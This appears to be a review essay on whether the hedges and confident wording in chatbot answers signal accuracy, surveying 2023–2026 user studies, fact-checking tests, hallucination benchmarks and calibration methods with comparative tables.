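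Another group saw five confidently worded wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. During those rounds, they relied on such answers 73% of the time and made the right choice 76% of the time overall. In the remaining 30 rounds, confident wording again matched correct answers, but their success rate recovered only to 86%. A third group instead saw five right answers worded with hedges. Their success rate was lower at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%.

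A few confident errors therefore left people less able to use the wording, even after it became reliable, while a few needless hedges did not. The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove people who were not trying. This may also have removed some who were trying but were misled. Participants also got prompt feedback on every answer, which chatbot users seldom get.

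### Chatbots in 2026

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading commercial chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's staff assessed the replies for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency included whether a reply expressed uncertainty, and timeliness included whether it indicated that its information might be out of date.

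Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. Recurring failures included presenting old information as current and stating rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the test, lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and gives examples of their errors. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots gave £8.86 as the weekly payment for asylum seekers, but the government had raised it to £9.95 in June 2025. Gemini and Claude gave the old figure without qualification in some replies.

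Another error came when Gemini was asked how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. It subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total of 14,526 up to 1 August and got 12,210. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included arrivals on 1 August. An exact figure like this looks as if it comes from official statistics, even without a booster such as "definitely".

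Repeating the questions daily also exposed errors that a single test could miss. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots answered correctly on some days (2025, when the women's team won the European Championship) and said 2022 on others. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, said the real problem was that the chatbots used the same confident tone whether an answer was right, out of date or about something that had not yet happened.

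Morris's remark is a fact-checker's description of the replies and doesn't include a rate of confident errors. Repeating 22 questions many times is a good way to test consistency, but the questions cover only a small set of mostly British topics, some of which Full Fact chose because they are contested or likely to change. The test therefore shows that leading chatbots in 2026 still stated false and outdated things without qualification, but not how often they do so across the range of questions people ask.

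According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, the start-up Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, as did nearly 52% of Grok's. Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden errors.

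If that is right, polish would have misled readers who took it as a sign of accuracy in those answers. But polished answers may also be longer and make more claims, which gives them more chances to be wrong. The company used its own AI model to grade the answers, and the model rated their overall presentation instead of scoring their hedges and boosters.

### Wrong answers in place of abstentions

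The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, says that "even leading models continue to give confident but incorrect answers at significant rates". Most available figures for the newest models instead measure how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have said that it didn't know.

The most widely reported of these come from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2025) publishes three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The index adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions. The hallucination rate has a less obvious denominator:

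Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + abstentions)

In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, and an index of 43, according to Artificial Analysis. Out of 100 questions, it therefore got about 67 right and 24 wrong, and abstained on the other 9. About 26% of the 91 answers it gave were wrong. Its hallucination rate is higher, at about 73% (24 ÷ 33), because that rate covers only the 33 questions it did not get right.

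The same calculation from Artificial Analysis's spring 2026 figures for GPT-5.5 gives 57 right answers, 37 wrong answers and 6 abstentions. Its hallucination rate was about 86%, and about 39% of the answers it attempted were wrong. In September, GPT-6 Astra had an index of 44, slightly higher than Fable 5.1's. Its accuracy was lower, so it must have given fewer wrong answers.

Some models abstain much more readily. In more recent results, for version 1.1 of the test, Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Argon a hallucination rate of 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Whatever its accuracy, Argon therefore gave at most about four wrong answers per 100 questions. But a low rate doesn't necessarily reflect much knowledge, since a model that abstained on every question would never give a wrong answer. The lowest rate in the September results was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a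 very small model.

Other tests also find large differences between models. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of models built mainly for Arabic, compares them with others on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Two of the three frontier models tested guessed on almost every question they could not answer correctly, while the Jais 3 models mostly abstained. The developers were testing their own models, with reasoning set to high effort.

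*PhantomBench* (2026) asked six openly available models about invented terms and entities, so there was no right answer to guess. Gemma 3 answered as if they were real 73.3% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 7.3% of the time. Across the models, the rate was 33.4% when the prompt asked what a concept meant and 16.2% when it asked whether the concept existed. Models that abstained more often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more often on real ones, so general caution may explain part of the difference between models.

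None of these figures measures tone. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) quotes an AA-Omniscience prompt that instructs the model to "answer with JUST the answer no explanation" and states that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. A model that follows these instructions can answer without qualification or abstain, but it cannot say "probably". The test therefore omits the middle of the confidence scale, where most hedges lie, and includes a warning against guessing that ordinary users seldom give.

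Some papers nevertheless describe their results in terms of confidence. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested an on-device model on 110 questions with false premises. It reports that the model abstained on 30.9% and "confidently" made up an answer to the other 69.1%. The two shares add up to 100%, so every answer other than an abstention counts as confident, whatever its wording.

### The rates side by side

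The table shows the main figures. Those for Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 are calculated from the published accuracy and index scores, and the approximate counts for Sadi and colleagues from their percentages.

| Source | Models | What the rate covers | Rate | Denominator | Scores wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadi and colleagues | Five open-weight models, May 2026 | Unhedged answers that were wrong | 40.2% | About 970 unhedged answers | Yes |
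| Sadi and colleagues | Same | Hedged answers that were wrong | 64.0% | About 200 hedged answers | Yes |
| Sadi and colleagues | Same | Wrong answers without a hedge | 75.3% | About 520 wrong answers | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues | Nine models, June–November 2023 | Boosted answers that were wrong | 47% | All boosted answers | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues | Same | Hedged answers that were wrong | 68% | All hedged answers | Yes |
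| Zhou and colleagues | Same | Wrong answers with a booster | 17% | All wrong answers | Yes |
| The Straits Times, on Forum AI | Four chatbots, published May 2026 | Answers with at least one factual error | Nearly 36% | Answers about elections | No |
| Artificial Analysis | GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Wrong answers instead of abstentions | About 86% | Questions without a right answer from the model | No |
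| Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Wrong answers instead of abstentions | About 73% | Same | No |
| Artificial Analysis | Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026 | Wrong answers instead of abstentions | 4% | Same, on version 1.1 | No |
| *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* | One on-device model, published 2026 | Made-up answers | 69.1% | 110 questions with a false premise | No |
| *PhantomBench* | Six open models, published 2026 | Answers that treat invented concepts as real | 7.3% to 73.3% | Prompts about invented concepts | No |

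These rates cannot be meaningfully averaged because they measure different things. The 75.3% is the share of wrong answers that lack a hedge, and the 17% is the share that contain a booster. A wrong answer with neither a hedge nor a booster raises the first figure and lowers the second.

Even the two figures that look most alike, 47% and 40.2%, were measured too differently to show that confident answers became more accurate between 2023 and 2026. The 47% comes from boosted answers, mostly to prompts that asked for markers, on multiple-choice questions where a guess is right a quarter of the time. The 40.2% comes mainly from plain answers in the models' own wording, and many of the questions lacked a detail.

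The choice of questions can matter as much as the choice of model. In *PhantomBench*, Gemma 3 answered 73.3% of prompts about invented concepts as if the concepts were real. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, a Gemma model made up answers to only about 26% of questions with a false premise. The versions of Gemma may have differed, but a gap that large is a reason not to treat either figure as a fixed property of the model.

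The confident error rate also depends on the questions used within a single study. If Sadi and colleagues had used only complete questions, the same models, wording their answers in the same way, would have had a confident error rate of about 35% instead of 40.2%.

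## The view that tone says almost nothing about accuracy

On this view, readers learn almost nothing about whether an answer is right from how firmly a model words it. The argument is that models state nearly everything as fact unless asked to do otherwise, and that readers cannot use wording that hardly varies to tell right answers from wrong ones. It does not depend on models making many mistakes.

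### Wording that never varies

Suppose a model words all its answers equally firmly. Any right answer then ties with any wrong one, so the AUROC formula gives:

AUROC = 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5

The result is the same whether the model begins every answer with "certainly" or every answer with "I think", and even if it is right 99% of the time.

Real models hedge occasionally, so the argument has to cover wording that varies a little. Let *h* be the share of all answers that a model hedges and *e* the share that are wrong. At best, every hedge falls on a wrong answer. The model then hedges *h* ÷ *e* of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, which gives:

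Highest possible AUROC = 0.5 + *h* ÷ 2*e* (if *h* is no larger than *e*)

A model that gets 40% of its answers wrong and hedges 5% of them cannot score above 0.56, even if every answer it hedges is wrong. To reach 0.8, it would have to hedge at least 24% of its answers. These limits apply when each answer is either hedged or not, and finer differences in firmness could allow higher scores.

Several studies suggest that the tone of ordinary answers varies very little. When Zhou and colleagues asked 2023 models questions without further instructions, 95% of the replies were plain. Yona, Aharoni and Geva found that models answer decisively even when they are internally uncertain. *VisionTrap* (2025) adds weaker evidence from unanswerable questions about images. In the models' justifications, "is" appeared 2,033 times, "suggests" 222 times and "likely" 123 times. But "is" also appears in hedged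 sentences such as "it is possibly a dog", and because the questions had no right answers, the counts cannot show whether right and wrong answers differ in tone.

### Certainty and assertiveness in political fact-checks

Ghafouri and colleagues first needed a way to score how assertive a text sounds, so they collected 800 texts in equal numbers from five sources: arguments written by people and by language models, newspaper comments, posts from a Reddit debating forum, sentences about scientific findings, and a model's explanations of whether political claims were true. Fourteen coders rated the texts from 0 ("not at all assertive") to 10 ("extremely assertive"). Individual coders' ratings typically correlated with the average rating at about 0.7.

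The researchers then trained several models to predict these ratings. They chose a version of GPT-4o whose error was less than half that of earlier scorers.

The main test used LIAR, a collection of 12,800 political statements that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had assessed. GPT-4 judged whether statements were true or false, explained its verdicts, and gave a number for its uncertainty. The researchers rescaled these numbers using a separate set of statements, so that about 70% of the statements scored at 70% would be true. They then compared the rescaled certainty with the assertiveness of each explanation.

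The rank correlation between certainty and assertiveness was about 0.3, where 1 means the explanations fall in the same order on both measures and 0 means no relationship. Certainty varied widely, while assertiveness clustered near the middle of its scale. This fits the argument about wording that hardly varies, although the explanations were usually moderate in tone rather than extremely firm.

A survey of 467 people in the United States tested whether readers' ratings of tone matched the scorer's. To get a wide range of tones, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each explanation twice. They told it to speak like "a confident CEO addressing your company" for the more assertive version, and as if discussing an unfamiliar topic for the less assertive one. Each participant rated four explanations, giving 1,868 ratings. The table gives the rank correlations.

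| Explanations | Scorer and readers | Certainty and scorer | Certainty and readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All versions | 0.593 | 0.054 | 0.145 |
| Less assertive rewrites | 0.048 | −0.017 | 0.080 |
| Originals | 0.400 | 0.140 | 0.194 |
| More assertive rewrites | 0.372 | 0.197 | 0.219 |

### What the correlations measure

The rewriting partly explains the low correlation of 0.054, so that figure is weaker support for the view that tone is uninformative than it appears. GPT-4o made explanations more or less assertive regardless of how certain GPT-4 had been, which would weaken any link between certainty and tone. The original explanations are a fairer test, and their correlations are higher, at 0.140 with the scorer's ratings and 0.194 with readers' ratings. The published p-values imply that there were only about 80 originals, so the 0.194 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from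 about zero to 0.4.

Errors in scoring may also have lowered the correlations. The scorer agreed fairly well with readers across all versions (0.593), but much of that agreement came from telling the rewrites apart. Among the originals, which are most like what a user would see, agreement was only 0.400. The scorer gave an assertiveness of 0.0 to one explanation that includes the phrases "did indeed suggest" and "the fact remains". A noisy score usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is, so the true correlation between GPT-4's tone and its certainty may be higher than the main result of 0.3.

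The meaning of "certainty" is a more serious problem. Ghafouri and colleagues describe it in their calibration chart as the predicted probability that a statement is true. On that scale, a score near 0% means high confidence that the statement is false, and 50% means the least confidence either way.

Suppose a model gives five statements probabilities of 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% of being true. It words its verdicts very firmly at 5% and 95%, fairly firmly at 25% and 75%, and tentatively at 50%. Its tone matches its certainty, but the correlation between firmness and the probability of truth is zero because firmness falls and then rises as the probability increases.

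To avoid this, researchers would have to convert each score into confidence in the verdict, so that 5% becomes 95% confidence in "false". Ghafouri and colleagues do not say whether they did so, and one of their examples suggests that they may not have. GPT-4 had a certainty of 0.03 about a claim that insured Floridians pay about $2,000 per hospital stay to cover the uninsured, and its explanation scored 0.68 for assertiveness. Ghafouri and colleagues present these scores as a mismatch. But if 0.03 is the probability that the claim is true, the model was 97% sure that it was false, and a fairly firm explanation would be appropriate.

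Even with that settled, the study would not show how well tone predicts correctness. The abstract contrasts assertive language with "actual accuracy", but the correlations compare assertiveness with the model's certainty, which can differ from its accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found no clear difference between the confidence that models assigned to their right and wrong answers. Ghafouri and colleagues' rescaling makes their certainty scores a better guide to accuracy than those confidence scores, but a direct test would have compared how assertive the explanations were for right and wrong verdicts.

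The results may also not carry over to short factual answers. An explanation of a political verdict contains many claims, and a model can state well-known background facts firmly even when it has low confidence in the verdict. One score for the whole text combines the tone of the background facts with the tone of the verdict. The study is good evidence that GPT-4's explanations did not clearly convey its confidence, but weaker evidence about whether firm answers are more often correct.

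### What readers can tell from an explanation

A different approach is to ask readers which answers they believe and check whether those answers are right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, using multiple-choice exam questions for GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 and trivia questions for GPT-4o mini. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

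The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which readers did not see. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability a model assigned to its chosen option relative to the others. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

Steyvers and colleagues describe two gaps between readers and models. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely readers' confidence and the models' own confidence match the models' accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. The last column of the table gives results from a later test, in which the wording matched the model's confidence.

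| Model | Measure | Model's confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| | Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |
| | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

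With ordinary explanations, readers did only a little better than chance, at about 0.59 to 0.60. These scores do not isolate tone, because readers could also use the content of the explanation and anything they already knew about the subject. Outside knowledge probably helped little with the exam questions, since participants who rejected a model's answer and chose their own were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answers they rejected.

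The text may have contained more information than the readers' scores show, since they may have missed useful cues. Readers also responded to some cues that did not help, such as length. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper's AUROC formula gives no credit for ties, so if the researchers applied it literally, readers who gave many answers the same rating scored lower than they should have.

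The calibration gap depends partly on how the researchers chose the questions. They selected roughly equal numbers from different levels of model confidence, so the experiment had a larger share of hard questions than the original sets. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on 63% of those shown to participants. Someone who expected it to be right 80% of the time would have slightly underestimated its accuracy on the original sample but overestimated it in the experiment.

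### What changes when the wording varies

Readers might have done poorly because they ignore expressions of doubt, or because ordinary explanations contain few of them. Steyvers and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 179 new participants. They had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the models' actual confidence in the answer. Readers' confidence rose as the wording became more certain, so they did pay attention to it.

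The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matched its confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings of "not sure" explanations only when the model's confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" explanations only when it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" explanations only when it was above 75%. In the remaining ratings, readers separated right answers from wrong ones better for all three models. For GPT-3.5, the filtering closed about two-thirds of the discrimination gap.

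Nobody in this experiment saw a full set of explanations worded to match the model's confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it would be with new readers. For GPT-3.5, the AUROC averaged 0.649 across all the cut-offs they tried, compared with 0.694 for the best cut-offs and 0.589 for ordinary explanations. Gains were similar in a further experiment, in which the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure.

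Better wording did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. They could recognise more of the doubtful answers but did not know enough to replace them with correct ones. A user who can look up a doubtful answer might benefit more.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) also found that people respond to well-placed hedges. When the researchers added hedges to exactly the turns where a model was wrong, participants' acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly. In another condition, the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, and 13 of the 42 hedged turns were correct. Those hedges made the model sound much less confident but did not significantly change how often people accepted its turns.

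*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) paired both correct and incorrect chatbot responses with signs of high and low confidence, so those signs could not help readers find the errors. Participants rated the accuracy of correct responses at 3.77 on average and incorrect ones at 3.62, a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The content alone therefore helped them very little. Because the study assigned the signs of confidence, this result cannot show how informative a chatbot's usual tone is.

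### Comparing right and wrong answers directly

The most direct test is to check whether models hedge their wrong answers more than their right ones. *MRI-Eval* (Radau, 2026) did this with 1,365 questions about magnetic resonance imaging. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B answered in their own words, and another model graded the answers. The GPT and Claude models were right 58% to 61% of the time, and Llama was right 37% of the time. Across all 5,460 answers, hedging predicted errors no better than chance (AUROC of about 0.50).

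This result is more striking because the questions varied so much in difficulty. On one area of MRI physics, GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models were right more than 92% of the time. On operating GE scanners, no model scored above 30%. If models hedge more on hard questions, pooling hard and easy ones should push AUROC above 0.5. AUROC stayed at chance, which suggests that the models did not give more warning about their answers on GE scanners, even though most of those answers were wrong.

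Radau chose this analysis after collecting the answers, and it covers only one specialised field. The instructions may also have removed some useful hedges. For questions about GE equipment, Radau told the models which scanner to assume, because they had given some noncommittal answers without that detail. This cut the share of noncommittal answers from 1.7% to 0.07%. Grading errors could also have hidden a weak relationship between tone and accuracy, since the grader's marks differed from a human check on about 10% of 136 answers.

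By contrast, the five open-weight models in Sadi and colleagues' study hedged wrong answers more than twice as often as right ones. After adjusting for differences between questions and between models, the odds of a hedge were 2.45 times as high for a wrong answer (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 3.93). Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, so these models' tone does carry some information about accuracy.

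Even if the difference in accuracy between hedged and unhedged answers is real, it is of little use to a reader. About 44% of the answers these models gave were wrong. A reader who threw out every hedged answer would be left with answers that were wrong 40% of the time, and would have discarded about 72 correct ones. The AUROC of 0.56 is also well below the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found in published work on models' confidence signals for factual questions.

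The argument from unvarying wording explains only part of this weakness. The models hedged only about 17% of their answers, but by the formula above they could still have reached an AUROC of about 0.69 if every hedge had fallen on a wrong answer. They scored much lower because more than a third of their hedges fell on right answers.

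## The view that hedges carry a weak but usable signal

A hedge can be a useful warning even if models hedge rarely and sometimes without good reason. In Sadi and colleagues' study, hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a reader with time to check only a few answers would do better to start with the hedged ones. Those who take this view also argue that a low AUROC, such as the 0.56 in that study, understates what wording can convey. Models seldom hedge unless asked, and they may use hedging phrases differently from people. If so, asking for hedges and converting the phrases into suitable probabilities should both strengthen the signal.

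### Turning phrases into numbers

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* starts with people's ratings of hedged sentences. GPT-5, Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worded the answers to 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, from highly confident to refusing to answer. Online workers then rated 10,000 of these sentences from 0 to 100 for how confident they sounded, with five ratings per sentence. Among the published examples, "I'm positive that the founding year of Pajarito, Boyacá, is 1853" received ratings from 85 to 95, and "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" received 45 to 65. A plain statement about where two people first met received 70 to 85.

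The researchers discarded any rating that was far from the average for its level of confidence, which left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. They then kept the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings, only 64 of which were from the highly confident level. This filtering removed careless ratings, but it probably also removed genuine disagreement, so the dataset probably understates how much readers disagree. The researchers acknowledge that one person could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% and another 70%.

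They next trained a small language model, called a mapper, to predict the average rating of a sentence. Its mean squared error was 51, or a typical miss of about 7 points on the 100-point scale. GPT-5's error on the same sentences was 183, or about 14 points. The mapper had an advantage because its training and test sentences came from the same models and were rated by the same pool of people. The mapper was also much faster, taking about a second to score a set of answers that took GPT-5 11 minutes.

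### Asking models to hedge

The researchers used the mapper to score ten models' answers to SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. One prompt asked only for a full answer in one sentence. The other also asked the model to convey any uncertainty "by precisely hedging this answer". The table shows six of the models and the average for all ten, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | AUROC, plain prompt | AUROC, asked to hedge | Calibration error, plain prompt | Calibration error, asked to hedge |
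|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Average of all ten | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

All ten models improved on both measures, but by very different amounts. Claude Sonnet 4's signal went from weak to fairly strong, while GPT-5's hardly changed. In a separate comparison, letting GPT-5 reason more before answering improved its scores with both prompts.

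The fall in calibration error is weaker evidence than it looks, because extra hedges would have reduced the error even if the models had added them at random. The models got many SimpleQA questions wrong (GPT-5 mini was right only about 20% of the time), so their unhedged answers greatly overstated their accuracy.

Random hedges would not raise AUROC, but refusals can, because the researchers counted each refusal as an answer with zero confidence. A model can therefore score well by saying "I don't know" at the right times, even if its use of "probably" is unrelated to accuracy. This may explain why GPT-5 mini scored 0.76 on SimpleQA with the plain prompt but only 0.54 and 0.57 on two easier sets, NQ-Open and PopQA. Still, asking for hedges helped on the easier sets too, raising AUROC by 0.04 to 0.14 for all three models tested there.

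Hedges that the models were asked to give were about as informative on SimpleQA as the percentages they stated, with average AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.67. On the two easier sets, stated percentages did better in five of six comparisons. The researchers used repeated sampling on eight models, and it averaged 0.73 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.68 for the same models' hedges.

### Wording compared with two other signals

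In an earlier study, several of the same researchers found a clearer advantage for wording. Tao and colleagues tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in subjects from physics to law. One prompt asked each model for a short explanation, an answer, a percentage for its confidence, and hedged wording if it was uncertain. They took three confidence scores from each reply. For the first, they removed the percentage and had another model, Llama 4 Maverick, judge how certain the wording was. The second was the percentage itself, and the third was an average of the probabilities the model had assigned to the tokens in its reply.

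Wording came out best on average, beating the next-best method by roughly 10% on both AUROC and calibration error. But the lead was much larger for weak models than for strong ones, as these AUROC scores show:

| Model | Accuracy | Wording | Stated percentage | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25% | 0.763 | 0.526 | 0.570 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 0.705 | 0.689 | 0.688 |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 0.728 | 0.706 | 0.646 |
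| Grok 3 | 77% | 0.774 | 0.790 | 0.703 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.684 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 85% | 0.741 | 0.776 | Not available |

The high score for Qwen3-0.6B is probably weak evidence about its hedging, because the judge tended to rate small models' badly formatted replies as uncertain. For the strongest models, a stated percentage separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as wording did. Token probabilities were sometimes better calibrated than either. For GPT-4.1, their calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.166 for wording.

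The judge may have made wording look like a better predictor of accuracy for another reason. The judge, Llama 4 Maverick, saw each question along with the reply, and it got 79% of the questions right when it took the test itself. It was told to rate only the certainty of the reply, but it may have rated answers lower when it recognised them as wrong. Tao and colleagues checked the judge on statements that nobody could verify, such as one about whether someone's boss owns a blue car, so their check could not detect this problem. They also left out an average of 17% of replies because they could not extract an answer or a confidence score.

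Hedges also seem to be a better guide to errors in some subjects than in others. AUROC for wording was on average over 10% higher in maths, biology, health and physics than in law, philosophy, history and psychology.

### Fitting probabilities to a model's own phrases

A model's "very likely" may not mean what a person's does. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled average human interpretations of 115 phrases from research in psychology and decision science. They gave models a list of these phrases to use in their answers, then used the human values to score how confident each answer sounded. The scores separated right from wrong answers better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school maths problems, where the AUROC was 0.41, meaning that its wrong answers tended to have the more confident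 wording.

They then developed a method called VOCAL, which chooses the values for phrases that best predict which of a model's answers were right, regardless of what people mean by those phrases. If a phrase always appeared alone, its best value would be the share of answers containing it that were right. Some phrases are too rare to estimate separately, so VOCAL also pulls the values of similarly spelled phrases closer together. The fitted values raised GPT-4o's AUROC on the maths problems to about 0.6. On science questions, GPT-4o reached 0.70 and Qwen2.5-72B reached 0.72.

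For GPT-4o on the science questions, the fitted value of "very likely" was 0.355, while people put the phrase at 0.853. "I think" had a value of 0.710, so it was a better sign of a correct answer than "very likely", though a reader would assume the reverse. VOCAL assigned 0 to "likely" and 1 to "absolutely certain", which suggests that the scale was stretched or that some phrases had very few examples. The values are therefore more useful for ranking the phrases than as success rates.

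### The objection that phrases change their meaning

Fitted values are only useful if a phrase keeps its meaning when the questions change. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested whether it does. For each marker, they calculated:

Accuracy of a marker = right answers containing the marker ÷ all answers containing the marker

They did this for seven models, including GPT-4o, on seven sets of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, common sense, maths, medicine and law. They prompted the models to include one marker in every answer, then used each marker's past accuracy as the predicted chance that a new answer with it was right.

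A table that converts phrases into probabilities worked well only on the kind of question used to make it. When the new questions came from the same set as the ones used to make the table, the average calibration error was 8.2 percentage points. The error rose to 17.7 points when they came from a different set, slightly worse than the 16.6 points for percentages that the models stated themselves.

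The order of the markers was also unstable. Liu and colleagues ranked each model's markers by accuracy on every question set and compared the rankings. The average correlation was 0.21, and the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached 0.37. Even between two sets of maths problems of different difficulty, the correlations were just 0.38 and 0.26 for the two models compared.

For example, a model might answer 100 science questions and 100 law questions, stating each answer either plainly or with "probably".

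| Questions | Wording | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | "Probably" | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Science | Plain | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Law | "Probably" | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| Law | Plain | 60 | 42 | 70% |

Someone who learned from the science questions that "probably" means 80%, and expected both hedged and plain law answers to be as accurate as their science counterparts, would overestimate the hedged law answers by 35 points and the plain ones by 25. The calibration error on law would be 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.29. Plain law answers are also right less often than hedged science answers, so the reader would be wrong to trust them more.

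Yet "probably" still marks the less reliable answers in both subjects, and the AUROC is similar, at 0.66 for science and 0.63 for law. A shift in a marker's accuracy therefore damages calibration but not necessarily discrimination.

Much of the shift that Liu and colleagues found seems to be of this kind. The accuracy of answers with a given marker had an average correlation of 0.76 with the model's overall accuracy on the same question set, so those answers were less accurate on hard questions largely because all answers were. The shift is still a failure to communicate, because a speaker who kept the meaning of "probably" constant would say it less often on hard questions and use stronger hedges instead.

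The unstable rankings are more damaging to the idea of a graded scale. Suppose answers with "I think" were right 85% of the time on science but 40% on law, and answers with "probably" fell between those figures in both subjects. "Probably" would then be the stronger warning in science and the weaker one in law, so a reader could not learn a single ranking that held for both.

Noise could explain part of the instability, since some markers appeared as few as ten times, which leaves a margin of roughly 23 points around their accuracy. But the average correlation was still 0.23 when Liu and colleagues required 50 appearances and 0.21 when they required 100. More importantly, the markers' accuracies were close together, so small changes could reorder them. A low correlation may therefore reflect many swaps between similar phrases, such as "likely" and "probably", which would matter less to a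 reader than a swap between "certain" and "unsure".

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* ranked markers by the model's internal confidence instead of by accuracy and found steadier rankings in 13 newer models. For most models, however, the rankings became much less steady without the unhedged answers. Together, these results suggest that whether an answer contains a hedge is a more dependable signal than which hedge it contains.

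### Default and requested hedges

Most of the stronger results come from prompts that ordinary users do not write. The table separates these results from those in which models chose their own wording without being asked to hedge.

| Study | Instruction about hedging | Main result | Default wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadi and colleagues | None | AUROC of 0.56 | Yes |
| *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, plain prompt | None | Average AUROC of 0.56 on SimpleQA | Yes |
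| Same study, second prompt | Hedge if uncertain | Average AUROC of 0.68 on SimpleQA | No |
| Tao and colleagues | Hedge if uncertain, and state a percentage | AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.78 for the larger models shown above | No |
| Duan and colleagues | Use phrases from a list | AUROC of 0.57 to 0.72 with fitted values, in six published comparisons | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Include one marker in every answer | Calibration error of 8.2 points on the same question set and 17.7 on others | No |

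The two results for default wording agree closely, although they come from different models, questions and scoring methods. Radau's study of questions about MRI found an even weaker signal, with an AUROC of about 0.50. Even the plain prompts differ slightly from what users write, because they ask for a concise or one-sentence answer, which may lead a model to leave out a hedge it would otherwise include.

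The main objection also rests on hedges that models were asked to include. When a model has to put a marker in every answer, some markers may be arbitrary. Unprompted hedges could therefore be more consistent than those in Liu and colleagues' study, though they could also be less consistent. Because models rarely hedge unprompted, researchers would need a very large number of ordinary answers to find out.

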